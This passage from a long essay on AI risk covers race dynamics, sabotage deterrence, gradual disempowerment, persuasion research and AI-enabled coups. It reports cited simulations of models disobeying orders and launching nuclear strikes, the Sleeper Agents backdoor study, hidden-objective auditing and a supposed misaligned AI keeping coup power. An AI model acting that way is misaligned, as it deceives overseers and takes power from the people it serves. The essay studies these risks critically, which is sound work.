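or full safety if this is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, it is zero. A small lead and strong hostility are each dangerous, even though every team would prefer a safe race.

More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the top two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, although far fewer were near the frontier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind took less care, which seems similar to the behaviour in the model.

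Later models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters no one, however large it is, because each side expects to suffer it whoever deploys first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. The difference depends largely on whether one side's restraint lowers the danger. Restraint achieves nothing if the rival will deploy an equally unsafe system anyway, but if the rival would slow down too, a larger danger is a stronger reason to hold back.

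The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong's race happens once, so a team that learns its lead is small has a reason to cut back on safety. In a longer contest, each side needs to see that the other is keeping its promise to go slower. Governments seem to be in something closer to the longer contest, since AI development takes years and they can adjust along the way.

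### The case against racing

Advocates of a race argue that the first country to build AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a payoff for each side:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 each | You get 0, the rival gets 4 |
| You race | You get 4, the rival gets 0 | 2 each |

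In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing overlook several dangers, including preventive war and nuclear instability, so they lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1.

Lowering the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 doesn't change the best choice in a single round, because 1 is still better than the 0 for losing. The best choice would change if a joint race were worse than losing, which they consider possible because human extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance. The lower payoff also matters if the two sides face the choice repeatedly, can see what the other did, and respond to a race by racing from then on. Each side then does at least as well by holding back if it values the next round at least half as much as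 the current one when a joint race is worth 2, or at least a third as much when it is worth 1. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so these fractions show only the direction of the effect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain such a large advantage. AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security against theft, so a capable state could steal a leading model and catch up. Better AI also does not immediately produce more drones or ships. Advocates reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, which makes slowing down less useful. But if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Treaties and laws also take time, and better software can't speed them up much.

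This is a convincing case that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit. It is less helpful to a government that is sure its rival is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such certainty is rarely justified and that racing makes the rival more likely to race, but they leave open what that government should do. Roussel (2026) likewise argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

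### Striking before a rival succeeds

A government that expects AI to give a rival a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. It could do so before powerful AI exists, since there are already missiles and hackers that could damage a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think companies could not currently stop a determined state from damaging one.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using this threat to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would have to expect sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres, and this expectation would deter every state from trying.

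Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A missile launch is easy to see, but progress in AI may come from better algorithms that leave no visible trace. There is no agreement on how much progress would justify an attack. Bombing a data centre also does little lasting damage if copies of the model exist elsewhere, and a state that fears sabotage may hide its work.

This proposal also requires a state to strike first, probably on uncertain intelligence, and the target may have nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, each side can wait and respond only if attacked. Covert sabotage might delay a project without starting a war, but physical strikes could cause the catastrophe that the threat is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, but prefer to rely on cooperation.

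### How likely a nuclear war is

The historical record gives only a loose limit on the risk of nuclear use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the risk had been 1% a year, there would have been about a 45% chance of going 80 years without it happening. Jensen and colleagues note that in 2023 the UN's disarmament chief warned the Security Council that the danger was at its highest since the Cold War.

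Forecasters' estimates are lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 8%. In a 2024 study by the same institute, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045, and the median expert gave 5%. Both superforecaster estimates come to about 0.05% a year, although a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths should be much more likely than one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Different people answered the two questions, but the inconsistency is another reason not to trust the exact figures.

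None of these forecasts isolates AI's contribution to the risk. The institute's study of epidemics compared forecasts of the same event with and without better AI, but there seems to be no equivalent for nuclear war. The experts' forecast of 5% by 2045 works out to about 0.24% a year, or 2.9% over a 12-year wait for transformative AI. If AI raised the yearly risk by half, for example, the 12-year total would be 4.3%, but there is no good evidence for that increase or any other figure.

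### Talks between the United States and China

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and China agreed to talk about AI risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's new name for AI, while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both accounts, the governments promise another exchange in or by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

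*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the governments were setting up the channel, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

If one country's AI agent attacked the other's systems without anyone ordering it, the first government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not intended the attack. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that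 an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Limits on the weapons themselves would be harder to agree on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. It argues that nobody can yet verify whether a military model would escalate disastrously, so no agreement on such models could be enforced. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but satellites can't detect a software change that lets a drone operate without a human.

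## Dependence on AI and the loss of human influence

Most handovers of control to AI are harder to see than a drone that fires without a human operator. A company or government office lets software do one more task because the software is faster or cheaper. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough of these small steps could permanently end human influence over the future, which they would count as an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or trying to seize power.

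### Why societies serve people

The argument starts from the present, in which economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideologies need living followers. A society that badly neglects its people tends to become poor or unstable.

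AI could remove this need. When a machine does a job better or more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps the person loses business to competitors that use the machine. Workers then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Strikes also achieve little if employers can manage without the strikers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of decline. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

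Governments would lose similar ties to their citizens. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Rulers know that police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, but an automated force might not refuse. AI could also draft and interpret laws to the point where citizens need an AI system to understand them.

The spread of harmful ideas has always had a natural limit, because a belief that destroys its followers loses the people who spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and mostly harmless sign of this. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

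One domain may correct another, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues think the influence can just as easily go in the opposite direction. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

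Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an earlier version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubted that a catastrophe would come from a malicious system that took its makers by surprise. In the slow part of his scenario, machine learning makes people better at achieving whatever they can measure, and the world drifts away from what they care about but can't measure. A police force might, for example, reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In the other part, AI systems develop a tendency to expand their own influence, which can lead to a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues leave out this influence-seeking and rely on competition between people and institutions.

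### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples rely on oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The same might happen under a government funded by AI profits.

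The Gulf monarchies support part of this comparison. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates don't tax their citizens' wages, and the citizens have little say in who governs them. But these governments give citizens free schooling and health care. Their rulers found it worthwhile to keep citizens content even though they did not need their labour, though this is easier with a small population and a large income. So the comparison fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

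Norway is the standard counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Venezuela is a mixed case, since it held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil and became authoritarian only later. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. On this evidence, a windfall seems more likely to preserve an autocracy than to destroy an established democracy, so the quality of a country's institutions when AI revenue arrives would be very important.

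The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers, teachers and officials, many of whom advanced AI could replace. It also doesn't fit countries without large AI companies. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that multinational companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. A state whose workers had lost their jobs to foreign AI would be more like an oil importer, and it would have neither wages nor profits to tax. It might still have a strong interest in its citizens' productivity but be unable to pay to support them.

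### What the conclusion requires

Gradual disempowerment would become an existential catastrophe only if AI outcompetes people in most roles, owners and voters fail to stop the process, and the loss of human influence is irreversible. Some of these conditions could be met more fully than others before transformative AI exists.

AI that outcompeted people in most roles would roughly meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Intermediate AI can therefore begin the loss of human influence in the economy but can't complete it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would make people easier to replace. Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues cite simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages first rise, then collapse before automation is complete. Machines at first make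 the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too many workers compete for too few tasks.

AI needs far fewer machines to fill some roles than others. A government might use software to watch a whole population long before AI could run the economy, and a few popular chatbots could influence what hundreds of millions of people read. If human influence starts to decline early, the decline will probably begin in surveillance and culture rather than in the labour market as a whole.

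The argument alone does not show that the loss of human influence would be irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI does not automatically meet either condition, just as people depend on electricity and still decide how to use it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how a loss of human influence could become permanent. Officials who keep dealing with visible emergencies stop maintaining the expertise they would need to challenge an AI system's decisions. Once this expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay. In his simulation, that point comes after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures follow from how he set up the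 model, not from data, so they show that the mechanism is consistent but not that it is likely.

Skills can fade much sooner than that. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. The doctors could presumably regain the skill with practice, at least while there are still people who can teach it. For intermediate AI, the realistic danger is a loss that is hard to reverse, which would be a legacy in the sense used earlier.

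### Whether owners and voters would stop it

Tom Davidson, who built some of the growth models described earlier, gives the most direct reply. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems don't own property, all income goes to human owners, and AI systems can invest it for them as skilfully as they would for anyone else.

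An invented example shows what this would mean for most people. Suppose everyone earns the same wage, wages make up 60% of all income, and the richest tenth of the population owns 70% of the capital. The table shows the income of the other nine-tenths.

| | Share of all income that goes to the other nine-tenths | Part of it that comes from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Wages are 60% of income | 66% | None |
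| No wages | 30% | None |
| No wages, and the state taxes half of all income and shares it equally | 60% | Three-quarters |

Without the tax, most people's share of income would fall by more than half, though they would be no poorer in absolute terms if the economy more than doubled. With the tax, they would recover nearly all of that share and depend on the government for most of their income. Davidson is right that humans as a group would keep the money. The example also supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that redistribution moves the burden onto the state.

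In *Also very rough response*, a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, and that formal power can become ceremonial. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Davidson asked why ownership would depend more on the state than it does today. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people who can work won't starve if they lose their savings, but pensioners who lose their pensions might.

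Another commenter disputed the example of the king, arguing that the history looks more like a takeover by force than a slow, unnoticed drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king, its allies overthrew another, and later kings gave way with those cases in mind. This suggests that people with formal power notice when they are losing it and fight back, which makes a quiet loss less likely, although they can lose the fight.

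Davidson's stronger objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies probably wouldn't compete so fiercely that they all lost control, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. He thinks a small group that meets repeatedly should be able to cooperate. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI reliably does what its makers want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much leaders control. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution instead of the person in charge, who often serves it too. One of his co-authors added that a leader might knowingly accept wealth and power now in exchange for letting AI take over later.

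Neither side has much evidence, but Davidson makes the stronger case on whether everyone would lose power. That would require elites to neglect their own interests for a long time. Most people could much more easily lose influence while a few keep it, because the few would benefit and would only have to let competition continue. A deliberate seizure of power by people would have a similar result. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, is far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control after AGI arrives and dies out as a result, though this estimate is based on his judgement.

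The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems should own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, and Davidson sees AI ownership as one of the few ways humans could lose their economic power. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems should have property rights, because those with property of their own would be reluctant to do anything that made property less secure in general, including taking it from people. This might make a violent takeover less likely, but a law-abiding AI system that reinvested its earnings could still acquire a growing share of the economy.

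Voters could act earlier by changing the tax system. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge, such as 10%, on the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. The revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so countries without AI companies would receive some too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that political systems often respond slowly to changes in the labour market, especially when companies present them as successful innovation.

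Kulveit and colleagues also recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that doesn't. They conclude that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he doesn't know of a good solution either.

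### How much people already hand over

Many organisations report whether they use AI, but this is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision. There seem to be no regular statistics on either. METR and Naam reported evidence from AI companies which suggests that people there still direct the work and mostly hand over short tasks.

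Governments delegated decisions to software before they had modern AI. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme averaged people's yearly earnings to estimate whether the government had overpaid their welfare benefits, demanded the money back, and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong. An Australian court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Legal challenges ended the scheme after about four years, and a royal commission later investigated it. This simple program did great harm with little human checking. Courts could reverse its decisions because people could still understand the calculation, but a more complex system would be harder to challenge.

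The largest study of individuals, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It was written by researchers at Anthropic and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They treat a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Losing a skill counts only if it affects one of these, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by that loss.

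Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. An AI that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would severely distort their view of reality. Users' value judgements are distorted when they let the AI decide what is right, and their actions are distorted when they let it make personal decisions, for instance by having it write every message to a partner.

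Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have around 76,000 such cases a day. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Some people immediately regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Moderate or severe potential for these problems was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in software development, at under 1%.

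Sharma and colleagues rated over 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase appeared even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics does not fully explain it. New models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People who give feedback differ from other users, and the makeup of that group may have changed.

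The exact rates are uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a loose match on a four-level scale. The study covered one company's product and looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss both later regret and later recovery. It also measured harm to individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are linked, because if teams of people and AI do work that does not reflect the people's values but outcompete everyone else, those values will have less influence on the economy. The study shows a small number of users deferring to AI to a worrying degree, but this does not establish that societies are losing control.

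### AI against expert persuaders

If AI can change people's minds better than other people can, its growing role in culture matters more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

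| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, the debaters still lost after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

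Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of text it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at a human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI might therefore have little or no advantage in a spoken debate, though this hasn't been tested.

The experiments measured opinions straight after a conversation that participants had agreed to have. A political campaign has to get people's attention first, its opponents can use AI too, and a shift of a few points may fade. The results do not show that AI systems will have political aims of their own, but they are good evidence that whoever controls a persuasive system gains a cheap tool for changing opinions, and that the human skills campaigns used to compete on may matter less.

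### How worse public knowledge would weaken the response to other dangers

AI assistants could weaken the response to an emergency they did not cause, as social media can in a pandemic. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few systems for advice, one mistake could mislead many of them at once, whereas the mistakes of separate newspapers and doctors partly cancel out. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* adds that whoever controls widely used models can influence which answers and examples people see. In Davidson's most convincing version of gradual disempowerment, people also choose AI systems that play down the long-term danger because they would rather not hear about it.

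Research on misinformation suggests a smaller effect. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group that looks for it. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that generative AI will change little because there was already more misinformation than most people wanted to read, so cheaper production does not create new readers.

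True but misleading claims may be a bigger problem than direct falsehoods, however. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated that vaccine-skeptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Many of these posts were accurate but misleading reports by ordinary news outlets, and far more people saw them. An AI system that selects true facts to support what a user already thinks could have a similar effect.

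Most of the reassuring research also concerns posts that people scroll past. A chatbot answers a person's own questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from such conversations. But the same ability to change minds can improve public knowledge. Their paper cites earlier experiments in which talking with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it led people to adopt them. The net effect probably depends on whether companies train their assistants to please users or to correct them. Severe damage to public knowledge remains speculative, but even moderate damage could matter in an emergency that required most of the population to cooperate quickly.

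### Slow adoption and willing delegation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the process would move fast enough to catch societies unprepared. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what AI models can do, the products companies build on them, and how quickly people adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest step, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators intervene. They also expect people to stay in control, and more of them to work supervising AI.

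This argument fits the gap between AI's benchmark scores and the length of the tasks people give it at work. It is weaker for personal use, where no organisation has to change. ChatGPT already had over 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote their study. Slow adoption also delays gradual disempowerment without preventing it, and the extra time helps only if voters and courts use it to react.

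Whether an organisation has a strong reason to supervise its AI depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business, while Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to make a company too slow to compete. A trading firm loses its own money when its software fails, so it has a strong reason to supervise that software. When a welfare agency's software fails, the harm falls on people who can't go elsewhere. Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out resistance is stronger where the people affected can see the harm and organise against it.

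Some critics question whether losing influence would be bad. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated AI systems could be a grave mistake. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accepts that humans might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI, or might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. It warns, however, that humanity could hand over control unintentionally and in a way that few people would endorse. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, compares humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of influence during the industrial revolution most people do not regret. But the people who gained power from the aristocrats were also human, and the aristocrats kept a place in the society that followed,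 whereas it is disputed whether humans would keep theirs.

Preferences measured in the moment are a poor guide to whether people would endorse the result. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs, judgements or actions more positively than average. Users who had adopted a false belief also tended to be satisfied, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted what they had done. If a person hands a decision to AI, sees the result and is content with it, that is good evidence that they are better off, but the evidence is much weaker if the AI also supplied most of what they know about the result.

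## Power concentrated through AI and made permanent

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anybody wanting it, but a coup needs someone to plan it. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use obedient AI systems to take power and keep it. Most people would lose their influence, even though no AI system had disobeyed its owner. Grey and Segerie classify surveillance that lets a government control hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, and a regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential one.

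### Why rulers have needed accomplices

Nobody can spy on or police a country alone. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, or roughly one staff member or informer for every 60 people. Accomplices can also refuse to help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent for elite troops, but the commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

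A plot gets much riskier as more people join it. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that none of 100 accomplices does so is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If AI did the work of 80 of them, the chance would rise to 36%.

Real soldiers watch one another, however, so their choices are not independent. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly back whichever side they expect to win. On his account, a whole army may go along with a coup that looks certain to succeed, and a few public refusals can end one that doesn't. A plotter whose machines can't refuse orders would have less to fear from such refusals.

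### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this possibility for Forethought in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The machines need not replace the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when nobody else intervened.
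- Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person while it passes for an ordinary product. Since companies use their models to build the next ones, the hidden loyalty might spread to later systems, including those that armed forces buy.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models. They would have the equivalent of a large staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers that nobody else could hire.

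The danger from exclusive access grows if AI automates AI research. The leading project might pull further ahead while needing fewer human researchers, so fewer people would be able to report a plot.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's system controls them.

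An attempted coup could also turn into a takeover by the AI itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter has to trust the AI with enough power to take a country, and would have few humans left to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then keep that power for itself. The commenter adds that if the system gave the power back, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

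### How much of this intermediate AI can support

Software already does much of the work of watching people, reading their messages and sorting them into lists, but no country can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. Intermediate AI can therefore replace many informers and some officials, but hardly any of the troops needed to seize a parliament.

Developers can already train a crude form of hidden loyalty into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be harder to train, because the model would have to recognise when to act without such an obvious cue.

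How well auditors can detect hidden behaviour depends on their access to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A government that buys a closed model has much the same access as the fourth team, unless its contract gives it more. Researchers planted the goals in both experiments, so the results don't show how well auditors would do against a developer determined to hide something.

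Exclusive access already exists for short periods, as when OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Open models soon catch up, but if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a group with even a six-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. That would help the group break into networks that others couldn't, but it wouldn't let them run a country. If AI research sped up, the same six-month lead would give a larger advantage.

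A handful of companies control these models, and some of them are large even compared with states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that Alphabet's yearly revenue of $183 billion, a 2021 figure, would rank 54th among national incomes. Revenue is a poor match for GDP, which excludes the cost of bought-in supplies, and a company has no army or courts. They think a race between a state and a company could lead to less care over safety, but probably not to fighting. A company's leader would more plausibly gain power through the systems the company sells to a government than by confronting one.

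### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens an existing regime comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

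Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Purchases rose only slightly just before an episode and much more in the following quarter, so a trend already under way can't easily explain the increase. Some other local change could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest caused by weather, which affects whether people gather but has little to do with police budgets, and found similar results.

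Testing whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at periods when the weather favoured protest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where police had already bought more AI. AI that other parts of the government had bought made no such difference, which suggests that police use of AI, rather than the wealth or modernity of the place, reduced the unrest.

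Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small-scale example of the substitution that worries Davidson and his co-authors, although people still made the arrests.

The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other. This weakens the old hope that dictatorships will fall behind because they stifle invention.

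They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their measure of unrest relies on a database of news reports, so it would miss protests that censors kept out of the news. If police bought facial recognition while censorship was tightening, some of the measured drop in protests could be a drop in reporting. The comparison with AI bought by other departments makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The result shows that facial recognition made protest less frequent in favourable conditions, but not that it could save a regime from a national uprising.

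### The same tools under other governments

Similar systems operate in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six of them from the first idea to current use:

| Country | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety | Reads car number plates |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Look for wanted people in crowds |
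| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Screened welfare applications |
| Israel | Lavender | Helps the army identify suspected militants |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Flags people to the police in Xinjiang |
| Russia | Sfera | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

Sania and her co-authors found the same features enabling repression in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between kinds of regime. Authorities reused administrative data for policing or political punishment, regulation left gaps, and staff skipped the human checks meant to prevent abuse. Some systems also recorded traits such as ethnicity that identify vulnerable groups.

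Both centralised and fragmented control weakened oversight. Security and military bodies often ran centralised systems without formal supervision. Fragmented systems involved so many companies and agencies that none was clearly responsible.

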